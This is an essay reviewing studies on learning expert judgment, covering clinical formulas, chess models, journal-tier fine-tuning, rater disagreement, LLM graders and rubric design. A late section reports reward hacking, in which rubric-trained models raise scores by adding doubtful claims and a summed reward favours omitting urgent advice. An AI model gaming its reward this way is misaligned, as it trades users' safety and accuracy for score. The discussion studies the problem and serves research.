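*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists, who had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic using only each patient's eleven scores on a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings against these diagnoses.

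For each psychologist, he found the weighted sum of the eleven scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the hospitals' diagnoses. He then rated the patients with each formula, and 25 of the 29 formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they copied. Even when he fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

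| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical formula copied from a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Best weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

The lens model explains why the gain was so small. A formula is perfectly consistent, whereas the typical psychologist's consistency was 0.77. Removing the inconsistency was worth

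0.68 × 0.46 × (1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.072

But the formula also lost any useful judgment the psychologist had that a weighted sum cannot express. This lowered its accuracy by about 0.046, leaving it ahead of the psychologist by roughly 0.03. It fell well short of 0.46 because it still used the psychologist's mistaken weights.

Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, found that even formulas that weight every cue equally predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does. So the particular weights that Goldberg's formulas copied may have contributed little to their accuracy. It may have been enough to know which scores matter and whether each counts for or against psychosis. One psychologist could easily tell another that, though people find it hard to apply such knowledge the same way 861 times.

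### Chess players who make different mistakes

A more recent version of this idea uses a group of teachers. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, only to predict the next move in transcripts of chess games. It sometimes played better than every player whose games it had learned from.

They proved that low-temperature sampling can make this possible. The network gives each possible move a probability, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly it favours the likeliest one. It picks a move in proportion to

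p^(1/T)

where p is the move's original probability. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the good move and the other 60% divide equally among six different blunders. At a temperature of 1, the network imitates the players and finds the good move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.25, it finds it about 98% of the time.

Lowering the temperature helps only if the players make different mistakes. If 40% of them find the good move and the other 60% all make the same blunder, lowering the temperature to 0.25 cuts the network's chance of playing the good move from 40% to about 16%. The network's move is in effect the result of a vote among the players. They could have held that vote themselves, so the network's play need not reflect any chess knowledge that none of them had.

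*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "skill denoising" and describes two other ways for a model to surpass its sources. In skill selection, the model draws on the right expert for each question. In skill generalization, it combines what several experts know to answer a question that none of them could. Only skill generalization produces a judgment that nobody had before. Abreu and colleagues found that several kinds of diversity in the training data help, but they used simulated experts, each with their own area of knowledge, and expertise in real professions is much less neatly divided.

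### Learning from where papers were published

Academics agree little when they judge each other's work. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites an average kappa of 0.17 between peer reviewers across 48 studies, and other research in which more experienced reviewers were no more reliable. Yet most people in a field know which journals are the best. Gong and colleagues therefore asked whether a model could learn to judge research ideas from a record of where papers were published.

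In management, the researchers sorted 19 journals into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited). A language model condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the results, the author names and the journal. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) four existing models on 4,479 pitches labelled with their journals' tiers. They tested the models on 120 pitches from newer articles, 30 from each tier, so random guessing would get 25% right. They also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 174 junior researchers, to sort the same pitches.

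| Who sorted the pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Eleven leading models of March 2026, on average | 31.1% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing | 40.3% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

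The best model was a small one that took about an hour to train on a single chip. Fine-tuning also worked in the seven other social sciences tested. The best model in each field scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology. Across the eight fields, the fine-tuned models were right about 95% of the time on the tenth of pitches where their confidence was highest, whereas the editors' confidence had no detectable relation to whether they were right.

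The editors' majority vote rested on only about three ratings per pitch, and the researchers dropped 31 pitches on which the vote was tied. A majority vote of more editors would probably have done better. But each pitch also had about 21 ratings from junior researchers, and their majority did no better than the editors', so averaging out random error is unlikely to explain the model's whole lead.

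Part of the fine-tuned models' lead came from learning where one tier ends and the next begins. The editors' kappa was only 0.047, but their Krippendorff's alpha, which here gave partial credit for near misses, was 0.31. They had some shared sense of which ideas were better but placed the boundaries between tiers differently. The researchers gave the editors criteria but no marked examples, while the fine-tuned models were trained on thousands. An exam board would have had the editors study some marked examples first.

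Fine-tuning improved GPT-4.1's ranking of ideas, but by much less than the scores on the four-tier test might suggest. When GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, had to say which of two pitches came from the higher tier, it was right 76.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 84.3% afterwards. This test doesn't require the model to decide where one tier ends and the next begins.

Gong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing a tier. These models reached 40.3%, while all four models trained directly on the labels reached at least 55.0%. The researchers think this kind of judgment is tacit and is learned more reliably from examples than from stated reasons. That would fit Cho and colleagues' study, in which maths tutors' replies contained things that their guidance left out. But a model trained on labels sees the right answer every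 time, whereas one trained on rewards learns only how good its own guess was. The researchers also tried only one version of reinforcement learning, in one field, and a different version might have done better.

### Good ideas or familiar journals?

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a paper's journal is only a rough guide to the quality of its idea. A good idea can end up in a minor journal because the study was weak or the reviewers were unsympathetic. A greater worry is that the models may have learned to recognise what each journal tends to publish.

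The list of management journals makes this fairly easy. The *Strategic Management Journal* is in the top tier, *Leadership Quarterly* is in the third and the *Journal of Organizational Behavior Management* is in the lowest. A model could beat chance by rating pitches about corporate strategy above pitches about leadership, whatever their merits. The editors had to rate the quality of each idea, so an editor who rated a pitch from *Leadership Quarterly* highly lost a point. The researchers also meant to remove each study's methods, but both full pitches they print as examples describe the study's design, which may be another clue to the journal.

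Gong and colleagues reply that if superficial clues revealed the tier, models without fine-tuning should have done better. Those models stayed near chance, although their training data probably included plenty about journals' prestige. But asking a model about quality does little to elicit a guess about the journal, while fine-tuning on tiers rewards such guesses. When the researchers tried a prompt that named lists of journals, leading models started matching pitches to journals by topic and style. They still did worse than the fine-tuned models, which must have learned something more, or learned to use the same clues better.

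Other results are also mixed. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 still placed 49.2% of pitches correctly when it saw only two or three sentences of each, so it did not depend entirely on details of wording. A smaller version of the model fell from 57.5% to 33.3% when its pitches were shortened the same way. Models trained on management papers averaged only 32% to 38% in the other seven fields, so most of what they had learned was specific to management. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the new papers, while the same model trained on recent papers scored 58.3%. The researchers attribute the drop to rising standards at the top journals, but changing fashions in research could also explain it.

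Citations are another possible label. According to Gong and colleagues, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong and colleagues, 2026) used citation counts as the signal for reinforcement learning. Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to accumulate, depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and are unavailable to an editor deciding about a new idea. But later information is what one needs to check a decision, and citations at least show whether other researchers used the work. Neither label shows whether the idea led to a true finding.

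The fine-tuned models were clearly better than the editors at predicting what management journals select. Testing whether they are also better judges of ideas would require a different measure, such as whether later studies confirm the findings of the papers they rank highest.

### Asking the patient instead of the radiologist

Radiologists grade knee arthritis on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something in the knee that the scale doesn't measure.

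In 2021, a team from Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley tested these explanations by training a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict the patients' own pain scores rather than radiologists' grades. The team then tested the network on 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain scores were worse by 10.6 points on average. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced this gap to 9.7 points, and adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it to 6.1. Much of the unexplained pain therefore had visible signs in the knee.

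The network also predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial group, so it was not simply recognising patients' race. But it needed training data from a varied set of patients. When the researchers left Black patients out of that data, the network explained about 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades did, compared with 4.9 times for networks trained on diverse sets of the same size.

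Neither measure predicts an individual patient's pain very well. The network's predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain, and the grades explained 10%. The network had learned something about knees that no radiologist had taught it, but the researchers could not say which features of the knee it was using, so nobody could yet teach that to radiologists. A network trained on the grades might have learned to grade more consistently, but nothing in its training would have led it to use signs that the grades leave out.

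Outcomes can also show that experts notice useful information but weigh it badly. In a study that Einhorn published in 1972, pathologists coded features of each biopsy and rated the patient's Hodgkin's disease. Their ratings had no correlation with survival, but a formula that combined the features they had coded did predict how long patients lived. Any student or model that learned from their ratings would have learned to weigh the features badly too.

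### Beating experts without learning from them

AI systems now outperform professionals on some tasks that have checkable answers, but a high score doesn't show where the skill came from. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it found the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the doctors scored 47%.

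Park (2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, describes the system as a panel of AI doctors that propose diagnoses and debate them. Park also reports TechCrunch's objection that real hospitals give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. Specialists may therefore already have the judgment that these generalists lacked, and may teach it to their trainees. The system may also have learned much of its medicine from textbooks and case reports, which doctors wrote to teach each other.

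*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models choose experiments in AI research, makes a tougher comparison with experts. The model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them. On eight open-ended tasks, Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt by a human expert on each task. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per task. With so few tasks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. That whole range favors the model, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

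Research supervisors wish they could teach this skill, and Opus 5.5 now has more of it than the experts in the test. But the model could correct itself during each task by looking at the results of its experiments, which don't depend on an expert's approval. Its success is therefore not evidence that experts' feedback can teach the skill.

### How much of the first claim survives

A model can learn some judgments that experts cannot teach. The knee study is the clearest example, but its network learned from patients, and the claim is about what experts' feedback can teach.

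Where models did learn from experts' decisions, the experts might have been able to teach people the same thing. A psychologist could have applied Goldberg's formula by hand. Nobody tried showing the management editors a few hundred labelled pitches, as an exam board might, to see whether they improved. Their low agreement shows that ordinary experience had not given them a common standard, but not that teaching would fail. This leaves a narrower claim, that a model cannot learn a fact about the cases from experts' feedback alone if the feedback contains no trace of it, however much feedback there is.

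All the models that learned a judgment in these studies had a large record or an outcome to learn from, but some judgments have neither. In 2026, Anthropic built a benchmark from experienced researchers' preferences between new proposals for AI safety research. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so agreement with researchers was the only measure. Anthropic estimated that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Its model Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The benchmark has only 92 comparisons, so the model's figure could easily be off by ten points, but even ten points higher it would be below the researchers' figure. To train a model to do better, developers could collect many more preferences, or carry out some of the proposals and see which ones work.

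## What happens when experts who disagree train and grade language models?

Developers trained the first AI assistants on the preferences of many people, who often disagreed. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, two researchers comparing a pair of summaries chose the same one about 73% of the time. In 2022, the raters who helped to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, also agreed about 73% of the time. That year, Anthropic found only about 63% agreement between its own researchers and the crowdworkers who compared its assistant's answers. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. These older figures don't show how often people agree about today's models.

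Anthropic published its comparisons, and many researchers have since trained models on them. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, checked the labels against eight highly ranked reward models. For 7% of the comparisons, none of the eight scored the human labeler's choice higher than the other answer, and for another 19% only one to three did. In one comparison, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the labeler chose an answer that suggests asking the dog what it needs over one that suggests a bed and some toys.

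Reward models make mistakes too, so Yeh and colleagues had three people label 160 of the comparisons again and explain their choices. These annotators could also rate both answers good or both bad. Of the original labels that all eight models and most of the new annotators rejected, 64% were plain mistakes. But where the new annotators disagreed with one another, mistakes explained only 2% of cases. More often they had applied stricter or looser standards (37%), cared about different qualities (29%) or faced a question of taste, such as where to travel (28%). Checking raters' work more carefully would remove the plain mistakes but leave most of the disagreements.

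The researchers then reversed the labels that all eight models contradicted and removed many of the doubtful comparisons about harmful answers. A model trained on the cleaned data did at least as well as one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts. However, GPT-4o judged the answers, and its preferences may be similar to those of the reward models that guided the cleaning.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

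*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) used three certified psychiatrists to test whether trained professionals agree with each other more than crowdworkers do. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with mental health problems and collected 360 answers from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. In a 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists went through the rating scales, rated practice answers and discussed their differences. Each then rated all 360 answers alone, giving each answer eight scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

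| Quality rated | ICC | Average, rater A | Average, rater B | Average, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
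| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Even on active listening, less than a third of the variation in scores came from real differences between the answers. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises reliability only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than about answers on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They disagreed just as much about answers to people with hallucinations. The mean absolute deviation of their scores, a measure of how far apart the scores were, was 0.60 points for suicide, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but 0.14 points is small on a five-point scale.

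In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. Rater A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly generous to any answer that couldn't. Rater B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and counted a safe but cold answer as a failure. Rater C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a model has no access to.

The raters differed most over boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer explains what an AI system can and cannot do and when to see a professional. Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of the answers, and to 96% of those that rater A gave a 4. Rater C wanted an answer to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

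Rater B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Jafari and colleagues conclude that the raters' disagreement is principled and that better calibration could not resolve it.

### Could more training have helped?

The scores for boundaries are the researchers' best evidence, but training might have changed them considerably. On the written scale, an answer gets a 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 if it makes the AI's role clear and recommends professional care when needed. An answer that recommends a doctor but doesn't disclose that it comes from an AI fits neither description. Rater C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and rater A on the recommendation. If they had scored the disclaimer and the recommendation separately, they might have agreed on both, since anyone can check whether a disclaimer is there.

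Rater A might still have thought disclaimers unnecessary. But people can apply a standard they would not have chosen, as examiners do with a mark scheme they dislike.

The harm scores cast doubt on part of the explanation. On the written scale, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so rater C, who gave high scores, found the answers safer than the other raters did. Jafari and colleagues take these scores as a sign that rater C found the answers more harmful, which would fit this rater's strictness elsewhere. Rater C could have reversed the scale, but an average of 4.73 would then mean that rater C judged most answers likely to cause death or irreversible harm.

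The researchers also report a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.20 for boundaries and interpret it as structured disagreement, worse than chance. But alpha can be negative simply because one rater is consistently stricter than another. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, alpha is about −1, although neither has ranked any answer above another. The ICCs may also be low because most of the answers were decent, with average harm scores near the top of the scale.

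Only one of the three psychiatrists represented each outlook, so we can't separate the outlook from that person's habits. The psychiatrists explained their standards after they had finished rating. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so the amount of random error is unknown. They saw only one message and one answer at a time, and each had to imagine the user. Rater B pointed out that two raters may imagine different people. A longer conversation or a short case history would have given them the same person to think about.

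Ninety minutes for eight scales is about eleven minutes per scale. Exam boards keep checking examiners after their training. Jafari and colleagues object that longer discussion might produce conformity instead of independent judgment. That is a good objection if the aim is to learn what psychiatrists think. But developers who want labels for training a model need a standard, and averaging the experts' ratings sets one without anyone choosing it.

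So longer training could probably have made the scores agree better, especially on boundaries, but it could not have shown which psychiatrist's approach helps patients most. The researchers call the study an existence proof and say other panels need to repeat it.

### Fitting a model to one expert

A developer could avoid the problem of averaging by training a model to judge as one particular expert does. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried this with nine experts, three from language research and six from the IT industry, who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which was already old and small. The researchers gave it different kinds of information about each expert, then counted how often it gave exactly the expert's score on new proposals. These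 are averages over the nine experts:

| What the model had to go on | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Instructions for the task only | 16% |
| A few scored examples in the prompt | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on scored examples | 33% |
| Model editing, with the expert's background | 29% |
| Model editing, with background and stated criteria | 26% |
| Model editing, with background, criteria and explained examples | 24% |

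When Lin and colleagues gave the model each expert's own account of scoring proposals, it became less accurate for seven of the nine experts, by 13 percentage points in one case. But scored examples in the prompt improved accuracy for every expert. The researchers suggest that the experts relied on tacit knowledge that their criteria left out.

The result has other possible explanations. Researchers developed model editing mainly to change single facts, such as who holds an office, so it may be a poor way to teach a general rule. Lin and colleagues didn't test the simpler method of putting the criteria in the prompt, and a stronger model might make better use of the criteria. The experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so they may have described standards they hadn't used.

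The model did worst on innovativeness, with 4% exact matches. Random guessing on a ten-point scale would give 10%, so the model must have consistently chosen the wrong level. The exact-match rate doesn't measure whether it put the proposals in roughly the right order.

Even the experts often fail to match their own scores exactly. When they scored some proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same and the rest moved by one point. Lin and colleagues don't give the number of scores, but there may have been very few, because the percentages they report are all multiples of one eighth. If 37.5% is typical, the fine-tuned model's 33% is close to the rate at which experts match their own earlier scores.

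### Models as graders

Experts' time is expensive, so developers increasingly have one model grade another's answers and use experts to check the grader. For example, in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for a good answer to a health question, and the model GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each one. To test GPT-4.1, OpenAI also had physicians make 60,896 of these decisions.

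Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, nearly all of which had exactly two physicians. Because the physicians decided 77% of the time that the answer met the criterion, they would often have agreed by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, is only about 0.37.

OpenAI measured GPT-4.1's grading with macro F1, which averages how well a grader identifies the criteria physicians said an answer met and how well it identifies those they said it didn't. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 when it repeated the test on a sample. According to *MeditronFO* (2026), physicians scored 0.672 against one another on the same measure, and Gemma-4-31B, a model with downloadable weights, scored 0.698. The models could have this small lead over physicians simply because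 they grade more consistently.

The graders' lead over physicians is uncertain, however. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, checked graders on 52 of the English cases. The graders scored about 0.67, while the physicians scored 0.728 against one another. On the Japanese version, two physicians agreed with a kappa of 0.51.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. Professionals from 44 occupations compared a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with experts 65.7% of the time.

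Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's, so we should expect experts to agree less as models improve, even if they judge as carefully as before. The grader also agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's strongest models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own answers.

In law, *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to grade legal answers, collects similar figures. On Legal Research Bench, a test of American legal research, a model's decisions agreed with the majority of three attorneys more than two attorneys agreed with each other, as measured by kappa. On PLawBench, a set of Chinese legal tasks, models' scores tracked experts' scores slightly less closely than experts' scores tracked one another.

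| Test | Measure | Two experts | Automated grader and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Macro F1 | 0.67 | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| GDPval | Agreement | 71% | 66% |
| Legal Research Bench | Kappa | 0.64 | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| PLawBench | Correlation | 0.84 to 0.88 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

The measures differ, so we can compare figures only within a row. The third row also favours the grader, because the row compares the grader's decisions with a majority of three attorneys. Some tests don't report how well the experts agreed with one another. In *LexRubric* (2026), for example, a model judge reached an average kappa of 0.59 with three legal experts, which could be excellent or mediocre depending on that missing figure.

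Scientists agree more often on whether a review comment is correct than on how significant it is. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged comments that people and AI systems had made on papers in *Nature* journals. Two scientists agreed on whether a comment was correct 85.8% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. It was low partly because, as these figures imply, the scientists called nearly nine in ten comments correct, so they would often have agreed by chance. They agreed on a comment's significance, rated on three levels, 59.9% of the time.

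### What a rubric settles

HealthBench's criteria form a rubric, a list of things that graders check one by one. A rubric can raise agreement because its writers settle some disputes before grading starts. In a small example from the Thai bar exam, three examiners graded the same 15 essay answers under the official regulation, with a model answer for each question (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*). Agreement (alpha) was 0.75 on the ten answers to two of the questions and −0.34 on the five answers to the third.

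The disagreement came from three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. The regulation has no rule for grading such answers. One more sentence could have settled this, but someone would have had to decide how they should be graded.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues then had 26 models grade the same answers. On the disputed ones, 22 scored as the two lenient examiners did or came close, and none consistently scored as the strict examiner did. Three leading models reached an alpha of 0.77 with one another on all 15 answers, compared with 0.36 for the examiners. That higher agreement doesn't show that the models grade more reliably, because they had mostly scored the disputed answers as the lenient examiners did. The study had only one strict examiner and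 three disputed answers, so we can't tell how common this is. But a developer who chooses the grader that best matches a panel's average will tend to choose one that scores as the majority does.

In HealthBench, narrow yes-or-no criteria seem to have removed most of the difference in how severely physicians grade. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians' general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, whereas the psychiatrists' average scores for boundaries differed by up to 1.7 points. The physicians still disagreed often. About 82% of the variation depended on neither the physician nor the criterion, and since no physician judged the same case twice, we don't know how much of it was random error.

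Some of the disagreement came from missing information. Physicians split on 28% of cases when a conversation left out context or was ambiguously worded. They split on 13.4% when the medical question had no settled answer, almost the same as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). So physicians can agree on how to answer a question that medicine has not settled. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest adding the missing information to the test conversations, but this would remove only part of the disagreement, because the type of uncertainty explained about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split.

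### What a rubric leaves out

Experts may recognise good work by qualities they didn't think to include in a scoring rubric. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause in a client's favour. For each task, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write versions at three levels of quality by telling it how deep, precise and nuanced to be. The lawyers scored some versions with a rubric that other legal experts had written, and compared others in pairs.

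When the lawyers compared versions in pairs, they preferred the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. When they used the rubric, they gave that version the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, and each evaluation took more than twice as long. The better and worse versions earned the same points on about three quarters of the criteria. The rubrics may have missed the depth and nuance that made some versions better, or they may have covered qualities other than those the researchers varied.

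But the better versions were also longer. The researchers reversed which version was longer and estimated that length accounted for about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance in the paired comparisons. Without the effect of length, the 66.9% would fall to about 56%, hardly better than the rubric. As with essays, length may reflect real quality, but a model trained on these preferences could just learn to write more.

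Developers also use rubrics for training, by turning the list into a reward:

reward = points for the criteria met / total points available

A rubric gives points for things an answer should include, and some rubric criteria subtract points for things it should avoid. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that when these points are added up, an answer can make up for a serious omission by meeting easier criteria. Suppose a user describes crushing chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, and 2 points each for five easier things, such as listing possible causes and using plain language. An answer that does all five easier things but doesn't tell the user to call an ambulance earns 10 / 15 ≈ 0.67. An answer that tells the user to call an ambulance and does two of the easier things earns 9 / 15 = 0.60. Training on this reward would favour the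 more dangerous answer, even if every expert agreed on the points awarded.

A model can also raise its rubric score while getting worse at whatever the rubric doesn't cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this even with a strong grader that applied the rubric correctly. In one such case, reported in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the trained model beat the original on 85.8% of prompts when judged by the rubric, but judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. These judges were models too, so the case doesn't show what experts would have preferred. The trained model's answers had, however, become more complete, much less concise and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for things an answer should include, so the model could earn more points by adding claims.

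## Can people teach each other things that models fail to learn from feedback?

A trainee doctor could also score well on such a rubric by adding doubtful claims. Most wouldn't, because they know what the rubric is for, even if nobody has told them. Much of what people teach each other may depend on this kind of understanding. If so, a model might fail to learn a judgment that a person would learn from the same ratings.

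### What a piece of feedback tells the learner

The one bit that a choice between two answers can carry is a maximum, and a rater who sometimes slips conveys less. If random error caused all the disagreement between the OpenAI researchers who chose the same summary 73% of the time, each chose correctly about 84% of the time, and one choice carried

1 + 0.84 × log₂ 0.84 + 0.16 × log₂ 0.16 ≈ 0.37 bits

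Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter. By that estimate, a twenty-word comment carries about 100 bits, the same as about 270 such choices. Much of that is only wording, but a comment also lets the reviewer name the fault, which a choice doesn't.

| Feedback | What the learner finds out | What the learner still has to work out |
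|---|---|---|
| A choice between two answers | Which one the rater preferred | Why, and by how much |
| A score | How good the rater thought the answer was | Why |
| A correction | A better version of this answer | Which of the changes mattered |
| A comment | What was good or bad about this answer | Which other cases it applies to |
| A principle with its reasons | What to aim for, and why | What it means for a particular case |
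| Watching an expert work | What the expert does, including things the expert hasn't noticed | Which details matter |

Apprentices usually get several of these from the same person, and can ask for another when one isn't enough. Their questions also show the teacher what they have misunderstood, which is why Irving and Askell let their judge ask questions throughout.

Models partly make up for how little each piece of feedback tells them by learning from a large amount of it. A hundred thousand choices by raters can reveal a preference that no rater could explain, provided the preference affected the choices.

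### Praise as a message

A learner can learn a lot from even a simple reward if they interpret it as the teacher intended. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked people to train a cartoon dog to follow a path into a house without stepping on the flowerbeds. After each step, the trainer could give the dog a treat, praise it, do nothing, scold it or give it a mild shock.

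Suppose a dog is four steps from the house, and its trainer gives it a treat (+1) for each step toward the house and a scolding (−0.5) for each step back. A dog that walks straight in earns 4 points. If the dog has ten steps, it can step back and forth three times on the way and earn 4 + 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 5.5. A dog that takes a treat to mean "yes, that way" will go straight in, but one that wants as many treats as possible will step back and forth first.

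In the first experiment, 36 of 39 people gave feedback that a treat-seeking dog could exploit in this way, even by their own account of which rewards and punishments a dog would accept. In a later experiment, 180 people each trained a dog controlled by one of six learning algorithms. Four of the algorithms were designed to collect as much reward as possible, and two were designed to treat each reward as evidence of what the trainer wanted. All the dogs learned to keep mostly to the path, but only those that treated rewards as evidence consistently went into the house. The others went back and forth collecting praise, and their trainers did not respond by praising them less.

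Simulated trainers taught the task to all six reward-seeking algorithms by giving rewards only when the dog entered the house. Human trainers failed with four of the six because they used rewards to send messages, and those four algorithms didn't process rewards as messages.

Human trainers eventually adjust their feedback. In a study by Ho and colleagues, people who were shown a dog that had walked the path perfectly for seven days gradually praised it less, until it was no longer clear that the dog would gain from one long detour through the garden.

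Human learners also seem to expect feedback to carry a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same thing. So human teachers and pupils share a convention of treating feedback as communication, which a reward-seeking algorithm lacks.

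The usual way of training language models mixes the two kinds of learning. The reward model treats people's choices as evidence of what they want, as the dogs that reached the house did with feedback. The language model is then trained to maximize the reward model's score, which is closer to how the other dogs learned. This may matter little for a single short answer, since the two kinds of learner differ only when one action leads to another. It should matter more for agents that take hundreds of steps and could earn credit for visible progress along the way.

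### Feedback meant for a particular pupil

Teachers also adapt their advice to what they think a pupil can do. A surgeon may tell a first-year trainee to call for help in a situation that an experienced colleague should handle alone. The trainee understands that this advice will no longer apply once they have more experience.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, 2025) tested whether people who label data for AI systems do something similar. One group watched a video of a self-driving car that drove well, a second watched one that drifted across lanes and crashed, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driver. A randomly chosen person from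 the crash group would be more cautious than a randomly chosen person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time.

The effect is small, with only 46 people per group, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The researchers counted only answers that people were extremely confident about. Nobody has shown that the effect holds for comparisons of written answers, though it seems plausible that a rater who thinks a model is bad at medicine would prefer it to say "see a doctor".

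In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues show how such beliefs can do harm. An agent had to cross a grid with cliffs along some edges, and took half its steps at random. When the simulated labeller assumed that the agent never slipped, the labeller's choices taught it to walk near the cliffs, and it often fell off. Likewise, an agent that never slipped did much worse when the labeller assumed that it often would. Developers often reuse old comparisons to train newer models, which may then learn caution that the raters intended for a weaker model.

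### What each learner already knows

Before a model gets any feedback, it has already been trained on more medical text than any doctor has read. A new neonatal nurse has read far less, but she already wants the babies in her care to recover, and she has had to live with mistakes of her own that hurt someone.

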